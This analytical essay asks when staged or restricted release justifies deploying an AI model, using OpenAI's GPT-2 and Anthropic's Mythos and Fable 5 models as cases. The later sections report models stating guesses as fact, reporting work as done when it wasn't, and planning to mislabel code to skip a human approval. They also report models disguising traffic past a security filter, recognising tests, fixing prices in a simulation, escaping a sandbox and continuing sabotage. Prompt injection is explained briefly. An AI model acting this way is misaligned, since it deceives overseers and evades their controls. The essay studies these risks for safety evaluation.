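# Releasing an AI model after fixing one hazard: when staged and limited release justify deployment

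## What staged release is and which risks it can address

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, to more people or with more capability each time. Developers who do this usually have a particular danger in mind. In 2019 OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 because it feared machine-written fake news and spam. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organizations. Once the danger seems smaller, the developer opens the model to more people or releases a similar one to everyone.

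A model rarely has just one problem. It may also give bad advice or ignore its instructions, and the work that reduced the first hazard may not have helped with either. A developer may want to release a model because it has reduced the hazard that held the model back, even though other known problems remain. What would have to be true of those problems, and of the fix, to justify the release?

### Four arrangements that people run together

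In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps. The first step can be restricted access, where the developer offers the model only to selected users, such as vetted security teams, but restricted access does not always lead to wider release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved, and that OpenAI called this a step toward broader availability within weeks. Anthropic, by contrast, said in April that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

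General release means offering a model to any customer or member of the public. Developers normally add safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm from a model. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers and can block them. A general release with strong safeguards may follow a long staging process or be the model's first release.

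Internal deployment means making a model available "exclusively for the developing organization" (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). It comes before the other arrangements and can continue for as long as a model is withheld from the public, since the company may still use the model every day to write code or run experiments. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use shapes which products exist later and how soon, and outsiders cannot examine it. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies run such models with incomplete safeguards, though they know of no public evidence either way. Withholding a model therefore protects the public from outsiders who would misuse it, but does much less about what the model itself might do inside the company.

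Developers also have to choose whether people use the model on the company's servers or download it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks access in six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and treats the choice between selected users and everyone as a further decision. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for keeping models on the developer's servers. Hosting gives the developer more control over what people do with a model and makes it harder for them to modify it. It also lets the developer withdraw a release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model.

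### Where the harm starts

Developers assess danger by risk domain, meaning one kind of harm at a time, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or harm to distressed users. Researchers group these domains differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses three. For a decision about release, it helps most to ask whether the harm starts with a person who intends it, with the model's conduct, or in ordinary use where nobody intends harm.

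Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to help hurt someone, and it can happen even when the model works as its designers intended. Developers worry most about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

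Misalignment occurs when a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, so nobody asked for the resulting harm. For example, a model might give confident answers that pass human checking even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. Tests before release predict this risk poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use, and find loopholes in evaluations, more often than they did a year earlier.

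Models can also harm ordinary users by making up facts, writing flawed code, giving misleading advice or showing bias. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness. Company safety policies concentrate on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI, and give these harms less space.

The three groups overlap and don't cover every risk. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could recruit a malicious person to help steal its own files, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Some effects of AI, such as lost jobs, fit none of the groups, and one developer can do little about them by delaying one model.

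Still, the sorting explains why a safeguard in one domain may do nothing in another. A classifier that blocks requests for working attack code detects signs that the user wants something dangerous. It would not catch a model that deletes files it was told to leave alone during an ordinary programming job, because the user's request was innocent. It would also miss a model that spends all night agreeing with every dark thought of a person in distress, because the conversation never involves hacking. Vetting users has a similar gap, because it changes who uses the model but not the model itself.

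Shah and colleagues separate the risks from hostile people from those of a hostile AI system because the two require very different defenses. They list some measures, such as monitoring and access control, under both headings. But a monitor needs different training to detect criminal users than to detect sabotage by the model, so a developer cannot assume that success at the first task means success at the second.

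Fixing one risk can make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Alignment makes a model pursue what its operators want, so a would-be dictator would get more use from an aligned model than from one nobody could steer. Their argument is about future AI that outperforms humans at virtually every mental task, and they suggest only that a milder version of the tradeoff might exist today. They also think that some approaches to alignment could avoid it.

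### GPT-2, the first well-known case

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. Such a program learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write on its own. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages, and its full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because people could use large models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam.

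OpenAI had no timetable for releasing the rest. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to what it called a staged release only in May. Each stage was a larger model that anyone could download.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
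| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process and a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI watched for misuse between stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) divides possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who can program well enough to build, say, a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI followed websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It found talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried them out. This is decent evidence about the two lower tiers but very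 little evidence about state-sponsored groups, which are much harder to observe, as the paper acknowledges.

OpenAI also worked with four research institutions, with mixed findings. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since a model nearly as convincing was already public. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available tools and models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. This worked for all four ideologies they tried, including white supremacy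 and jihadist Islamism.

Detection also fell short. OpenAI's best detector recognized text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If the 95% detector's errors fell evenly across human and model text, a platform using it would wrongly flag about 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

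OpenAI released the full model anyway. Solaiman and colleagues cited the useful things people had built with GPT-2 (such as code completion and grammar correction), the minimal evidence of planned misuse, the research on detection and bias, and the caution that other labs had shown. Replication was another reason. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models, so withholding the model could no longer keep the ability from anyone determined to have it.

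These grounds do not include any repair to the model. In November, OpenAI released the same model it had described in February. By then it had learned more about how people used the smaller versions and what they could get elsewhere, and it judged the danger lower than it had feared. That can be a good reason to release a model, but it is different from having fixed the model, and it depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer investigated.

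Nine months of staged release produced a description of GPT-2's biases but no remedy, although OpenAI had named bias among its worries in February. OpenAI's team gave the model short prompts, collected at least 100 completions of each and sorted them into categories. GPT-2 tended to make criminals male and to connect the word "God" with Christianity. It described female victims as suffering sexual violence and domestic abuse more often than male victims. Given a sentence in Bangla, it mostly produced English or a mix of English and another script, and the Bangla it did produce was often gibberish. The team found no statistically significant difference in gender, race or religious bias between the two largest models, so holding back the bigger one from August to November probably protected nobody from those biases. OpenAI published examples along with a model card, a short document on a model's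 uses and limits. It said that its tests were not comprehensive and that the field had no standard way to study bias.

### What the steps are for

Staging is meant mainly to give defenders time. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the delay would let researchers prepare for misuse and let the public grow more skeptical of what it reads. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* applied the same idea by giving companies such as Microsoft and Cisco a "head start" with Claude Mythos Preview. Time helps most when someone can use it to remove the danger, as when a software owner patches a flaw before an attacker finds it. There was no such patch for GPT-2, only detectors that were not good enough. Outside defenders can do less against misalignment, so the time helps mainly if the developer uses it to change or contain the model.

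Staging should also produce evidence from real use. Developers need this evidence because tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue of safety practices, recommends starting with a small, selected group, so that the developer has longer to notice problems and each problem does less damage. However, the choice of first users determines what the developer learns. A few hundred security engineers will find out a lot about a model's hacking abilities but are unlikely to discover how it treats a lonely fourteen-year-old. A model can therefore pass through careful stages in one domain and reach the public with hardly any evidence in another. A stage that lasts only weeks may also be too short to answer some questions. Solaiman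 estimates that substantial research on social effects takes multiple weeks, months and sometimes years.

The last purpose of staged release is to keep open the option to stop. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the largest one. It could cancel that release but not recall the models people had already downloaded. A leak can also remove the option to stop. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, planning to release a downloadable version later, but the model's files leaked after 12 days.

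The developer of a hosted model can switch off access after release. O'Brien reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Switching a model off prevents further use but does not undo an attack that has already happened. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and people are more likely to notice a break-in at a bank than a slow change in how people think or feel.

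## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: what was withheld, what was fixed and what remained

Anthropic's own documents show that the model it released to the public in 2026 was a successor to the one it had withheld, with safeguards against more than hacking. Several known problems remained that those safeguards did not address. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, described the release more simply, saying that Anthropic had judged "this model" too disruptive for all but a handful of organizations and then released a public version less than three months later. That account resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which ended with the publication of the same model OpenAI had described nine months earlier.

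### From internal use to restricted access

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's published report on its abilities, tests and known problems, describes a 24-hour alignment review that the company held before letting staff use the model widely. It was the company's first such review, and it was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own computer systems. The review went well, and internal use began on February 24, 2026.

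Testing then showed a large jump in hacking ability. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a software maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced it would offer the model only to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. It made that choice "largely due to" the model's hacking skills.

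"Largely" allows for other reasons, but Anthropic's ratings of the other dangers suggest that those dangers were not decisive. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, though not negligible. It expected, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even after a general release. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, but added that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable.

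According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic therefore set its own condition for a wider release. It later said it hoped to offer this level of ability to all users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. That condition does not cover how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

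Restricted access also changed which tests mattered. In April Anthropic moved its results on user wellbeing and political bias to an appendix because it expected only a small number of people to use the model. This was reasonable for a tool used by security engineers, but the behavior most relevant to ordinary users therefore got the least attention during the restricted stage.

### The June release was a different model

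On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. The partners who already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, which has the safeguards against hacking lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, they have the same weights (parameters) but different safeguards.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 have different weights. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called Mythos 5 an "upgrade" to Mythos Preview and said it was comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. Anthropic therefore trained a successor, put safeguards around it and released that, rather than fixing and releasing the model it had withheld.

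The two months of restricted use involved Mythos Preview, a close relative of Fable 5, and not Fable 5 itself. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview had behaved in limited use broadly as its tests predicted, and it thought a dramatic change between two such similar models unlikely, though possible. That is a fair argument, but observing Fable 5 in restricted use would have provided stronger evidence.

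The successor was also at least roughly as good at hacking. In one test, Anthropic asked models to turn flaws in Firefox into working attack code. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic then sold to everyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found the two Mythos models about equal overall. Each completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Only Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

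The hacking ability is therefore still in Fable 5's weights. The fix consists mainly of classifiers that block requests and a fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8, which answers them instead. This makes the ability hard for the public to reach, but someone who got past the classifiers could still use it in full.

### Safeguards in four areas

Hacking was the main public reason for withholding Mythos Preview, but Fable 5's new classifiers cover three other areas as well.

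Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, so it chose to send most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8.

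Another is distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training a different model on its answers. Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. It feared that someone could release the copies without adequate safeguards.

The last area is frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. The company also has a commercial interest here. In his review of the release, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's motives could be a mixture of safety and competition, and that both were legitimate.

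He objected strongly to how the company first did it. At launch, when this safeguard was active, Fable 5 gave users less effective help without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but many users were furious, since anyone who got a disappointing answer could suspect sabotage. Within 48 hours Anthropic apologized and switched to a visible fallback. It warned that users would see more false alarms as a result, because people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it.

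Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the hacking risk, but the repair also had to cover biology. In April the company expected the risk from novel biological weapons to stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. By June it had a more capable model and thought it needed new classifiers for that same risk. Other risks can change during a delay if the developer keeps improving the model, and in this case Anthropic trained a model that was more dangerous in biology while it was building defenses against hacking.

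### Weapons risk after the new safeguards

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. Anthropic rated the residual risk from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for novel chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty.

The company's policy sets two capability thresholds for these weapons, and crossing either calls for extra safeguards or a fresh risk assessment. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain them and use them. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but said this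 was much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed it came from a planning exercise with a beneficial goal. Six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

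Other tests, however, showed limits to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

Mowshowitz thought the model probably posed the danger that the threshold was meant to capture, whatever the policy's exact wording. The rice exercise gives that view some support, but it involved only six teams, and nobody tested their designs in a laboratory. His disagreement with Anthropic is also narrower than it looks, since Anthropic thought the model might now replace world-class experts in a few areas.

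Some of this residual risk would have remained even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 from the public, because attackers could also steal the weights of a withheld model. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that such attackers were prioritizing this.

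### Reckless actions

Mythos 5 sometimes took damaging actions to finish a task a user had given it. Anthropic found this while using the model itself, and searched 886 everyday uses by staff for problems. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those 9, company rules required two people to approve code written by an AI. The model planned to label its code as a human's work so that it would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

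Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal traffic gave a much lower rate, with attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. The two figures are hard to compare because a single everyday use can contain hundreds of responses, and the monitoring probably targeted more serious conduct. In one of the serious cases it caught, the model disguised its network traffic to reach a site that a security filter had blocked, after noting in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls.

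Anthropic also compared models using records of real programming sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each record off just before the destructive step, let different models continue for up to eight actions and had another model judge the results. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more, for instance a shared database where another model might have damaged only local code. Anthropic called the result an apparent regression, although such behavior remained rare, with 1–2% of sessions flagged.

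None of the four new classifiers addresses this behavior, because the user's request is innocent. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, largely because it found no sign that the model had harmful goals of its own. But general release meant Anthropic had to consider new ways harm could arise, such as the use of Fable 5 inside major governments.

### Awareness of tests

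Anthropic's confidence about alignment depends heavily on tests, and Mythos 5 could often tell when it was being tested. In one scenario, a pharmacy's computer was about to dispense a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behavior for the test would be. Anthropic described the rates of such awareness as "significant", similar to Opus 4.8's and higher than those of other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested could distinguish the institute's evaluations from real use when asked to.

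In a simulation by Andon Labs, a testing company, Fable 5 ran a vending machine business against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it was the only one of the three to start fixing prices. It did so despite calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It also reasoned that it could reasonably skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated. Fable 5 might be more scrupulous with real money, but another model might behave well in a test and be less careful outside it. A tester who sees only the test cannot easily tell which kind of model this is.

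To find out, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model linked to awareness of being tested, weakened them and reran 200 scenarios. Weakening one of the three patterns made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, especially by accepting claims of permission that it could not verify. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

Anthropic concluded that test awareness was unlikely to be hiding egregious misbehavior in the kinds of situation it had tested. The experiment supports that conclusion only modestly. Weakening unrelated patterns as a control sometimes increased misbehavior by a comparable amount, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. The company's measures of awareness also agreed only weakly with one another. Anthropic had other grounds for its conclusion, including months of real use inside the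 company. But test awareness differs from the reckless actions because it makes the other alignment results less informative.

### Long conversations about self-harm and child safety

To assess risks to ordinary users, Anthropic tests whole conversations as well as single questions. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Anthropic then scores whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation.

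Anthropic ran these tests both with the system prompt used on claude.ai, its chat site, and with no system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic tested without one because developers who build their own products on the model do not get the company's instructions automatically. The Mythos models are not available on claude.ai.

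| Model | Self-harm, no system prompt | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, no system prompt | Child safety, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | – | 89% (±5) | – |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | – | 85% (±5) | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |

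Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 scored 16 points below Mythos Preview on conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the error margins are wide. Mythos Preview's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, and Mythos 5's from 40% to 68%. If these are the usual 95% margins, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, so chance alone could explain it.

The experts who read the transcripts judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which makes a real decline more likely. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, which is clinically contested advice, and it was more likely than Mythos Preview to give users a diagnosis they had not mentioned. One improvement was that it agreed less readily when a user insisted that nothing would ever change.

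Fable 5 looks worse than Mythos Preview. Compared with Opus 4.8, it scores about the same without a system prompt and better on claude.ai, by 96% to 85%. The margins of the two claude.ai scores also overlap slightly, but the difference is large enough that it is probably real. Opus 4.8 is the more useful comparison for a release decision because the public could already talk to it, but had never been able to talk to Mythos Preview. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 therefore shows how the release changed existing risks, and suggests that it made claude.ai somewhat safer for people in distress.

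That finding does not apply to every product built on the model. A person in distress may be using another company's app, whose developer may have written no instructions on self-harm. Anthropic encouraged developers to add comparable safeguards. Even on claude.ai, the system prompt reduced the contested suggestions and the unprompted diagnoses, but it did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as an effective way to cope. Anthropic said it would consider addressing this in the training of future models.

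The child safety scores are less concerning. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to every single-question request in that domain and roughly matched Opus 4.8 in longer conversations. Reviewers found two weaknesses. When a user asked about the warning signs of grooming, as a worried parent might, Mythos 5 identified the risk of misuse and added warnings, but it gave more operational detail than Mythos Preview had, including examples of the language abusers use. In a few other cases, the visible summary of the model's reasoning contained sensitive material that its final answer correctly left out. Anthropic wrote that the claude.ai system prompt largely resolved these problems, and it planned further work on the reasoning summaries after launch.

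Mythos 5 doesn't always compare favorably with Opus 4.8. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in, say, a web page so that a model reading the page will obey them. When the models operated a web browser with the safeguards then in use, these attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already developed better safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, but it released the model before fully deploying them. When it published the results, it was planning to add them to its products.

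### What changed in later versions

Apart from a suspension of access in June, the first big change after launch was to the safeguards. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still blocked work with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The change made the model more useful to biologists, as Anthropic had promised in June, but did not address the problems outside the classifiers.

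Version 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version reports progress in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Anthropic again released one model in two forms, and the public one had extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic released version 5.2 on November 9. In June, early users of Mythos 5 had complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found version 5.2 communicated more clearly. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are still one model, and Anthropic credits the cybersecurity and biology safeguards with allowing it to offer Fable to everyone. Five months after the first release, the company still controlled access to the dangerous abilities, and it had expanded the programs through which organizations can apply to use them.

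Clearer writing is not evidence that the model handles self-harm better or takes fewer reckless actions. To show either improvement, Anthropic would have to run the same tests on the old and new versions, because it revises its tests between releases and older models' scores change when it does. It would also need more conversations than it used in June, because with margins of error of 14 points, even a substantial improvement could look like chance.

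Outside reviewers did not accept all of Anthropic's ratings for the new version either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the rating for the risk that AI will automate research in fields such as weapons and AI itself under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

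## The argument from a fixed hazard to a release, in four premises

When a company fixes the problem that held a model back, releasing the model can look like the natural next step. But a successful fix doesn't justify a release by itself. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The company had already judged every other risk acceptable for general release.
2. The hazard that caused the delay is now acceptably low.
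3. Neither the repair nor the wider access pushes another risk above its acceptable level.
4. Risks that are acceptable one by one are also acceptable together, given the benefits of the release.

Therefore, the release is justified.

The argument is valid, so if all four premises are true, the conclusion must be too. The hazard that caused the delay is acceptable by premise 2. Every other risk was acceptable before (premise 1) and still is (premise 3). Each risk is therefore acceptable on its own, and premise 4 extends this to all of them together. The proof assumes that the company's earlier judgments about risk were correct, which they may not have been.

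Premise 1 specifies "for general release" because a risk that is acceptable when fifty security teams have access may not be acceptable when millions of strangers do. The judgments also have to apply to the model the company releases, which matters here because Anthropic withheld one model and released its successor. Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold, because several risks just under their limits may add up to an unacceptable total.

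If a premise is false, the release may still be a good idea, but the company needs another argument for it. The simplest alternative is to assess every risk from scratch just before release, so that the company no longer relies on what it concluded when it held the model back.

### What companies announce

Companies usually discuss only premise 2 when they announce such a release, probably because people remember the original hazard. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) said that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" them. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Axios likewise summed up the launch by saying that Anthropic believed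 its new guardrails made the model safe enough for the public.

Anthropic still explains the release this way. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, says in its questions and answers that people could misuse such a model for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, and that Anthropic therefore built the Fable models with safeguards in risky areas. The explanation now includes biology as well as hacking, but it still covers only misuse.

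Some of Anthropic's statements were broader. In April it wrote that it needed "cybersecurity (and other) safeguards", although it was describing safeguards that block dangerous outputs. Its June announcement also reported, in a short paragraph on alignment, that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8, a model already on sale. That is a partial case for premise 1, and the rest is in a system card of more than 300 pages.

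### One sufficient reason can hide others

A company should withhold a model if even one risk is too high. If it withheld a model because of its hacking ability, it might still have withheld the model without that ability, because other risks may also have been too high. The company may not even have checked, since it has little reason to finish studying the dangers of a public release it has already ruled out.

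Suppose two companies build the same homework tutor, and each discovers that it will explain how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. Both delay its release, add a filter that blocks such answers, and announce that they have solved this problem and are opening the tutor to every school.

The first company had finished its review before the delay. Its staff had tested the tutor for wrong answers, for bias in marking and for how it talks to pupils with eating disorders, and had found each risk within limits set in advance for use by the general public. After adding the filter, they repeated the tests in case the filter also blocked useful warnings about which products not to mix, and found that nothing had got worse. The remaining risks were small even when added up, and pupils learned a lot from the tutor. All four premises hold, so this company's argument succeeds.

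The second company got the chemistry result in the first week and then stopped testing, because it wasn't releasing the tutor to schools anyway. For six months the tutor's only users were forty chemistry teachers. The filter works as well as the first company's, so premise 2 is true. But nobody has asked the tutor for a crash diet while posing as a thirteen-year-old, and the company cannot say it had judged this risk acceptable, so its argument fails at premise 1.

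The second company's tutor might be harmless, since it is identical to the first company's and therefore exactly as safe. But the second company has no evidence that its tutor is safe, and a parent who reads the two announcements cannot tell which company has done the safety work.

### What Anthropic had examined by April

Anthropic was in a better position than the second company, but it had not established premise 1 when it withheld Mythos Preview. It had made the right kind of judgment about one major risk, novel chemical and biological weapons, because it had considered a release to everyone when it rated that danger.

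It did not do the same for misalignment. Its rating of that risk comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day the company announced the model. The rating covers six ways the model could do serious harm from within an organization, chiefly Anthropic. The model might, for example, do deliberately poor work on safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic judged that the lack of a general release for Mythos Preview reduced dangers from outside use "to the extent that we do not consider them in this report".

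That was a reasonable way to assess a restricted model. It also shows that one sufficient reason can leave other questions open. If the hacking problem had been solved on April 8, Anthropic would still have had to work out what a misaligned model could do if released to the public.

In June, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 added two dangers that the company had already considered for its previous public models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8: that the model might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic thought the model unlikely to have goals that would lead it to do either. It also expected governments to use the model in limited ways, and its terms of service forbid rival developers from using the model to build competing ones.

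Some of this evidence is thin. Anthropic based its view of how the model would behave in these settings partly on "a few very lightweight assessments". It counted monitoring as only a weak protection, because it sees much less of what happens at other organizations than in its own offices. It also said that its limited view of government use makes it harder to catch hidden behavior that an outsider might have planted by tampering with training data. Still, Anthropic did not simply apply its April rating to a situation the rating had never covered. The mistake is in the popular account of the release, in which hacking was the only obstacle and Anthropic removed it.

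It is also unclear how much any of these alignment assessments can establish. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected any harmful goals the model consistently pursued. A post on Redwood's blog argues that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, premise 1 may be true for Fable 5 mainly because the model isn't capable enough to do the worst things. A company could not count on that for much stronger models.

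### Was hacking the wrong focus?

Some critics thought the focus on hacking had drawn attention away from a more important danger. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to look beyond what a criminal could ask the model to do. They wanted more attention to what a very capable model does by itself when it has a hard goal, some freedom to act and imperfectly enforced limits. By loss of control they mean roughly that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways the operators may not notice or be able to stop.

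Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own documents. An early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted computing environment and then posted details of its escape on public websites. In another case, the model was asked to end one evaluation job and shut down others too. Using tools that examine the model's internals, Anthropic found activity linked to concealment during some of these episodes. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy.

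They also cite a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models a record of an AI that had already started to sabotage research, to see whether they would continue. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly.

This evidence supports concern more than alarm. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved", though not free of such behavior. The model did not begin any sabotage when the institute gave it ordinary research tasks. Continuing a plan that someone else wrote into the record is different from forming one, although a tendency to continue such plans could matter if an attacker planted the first steps.

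Verma and Tkeshelashvili also object to a comparison that Anthropic used to explain how its best-aligned model could carry its greatest alignment risk. In that comparison, a skilled mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. They reply that a climber can choose to stay at home, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is the AI. This is a fair point about consent, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's main claim, which they accept, that a more capable model can do more harm when it fails.

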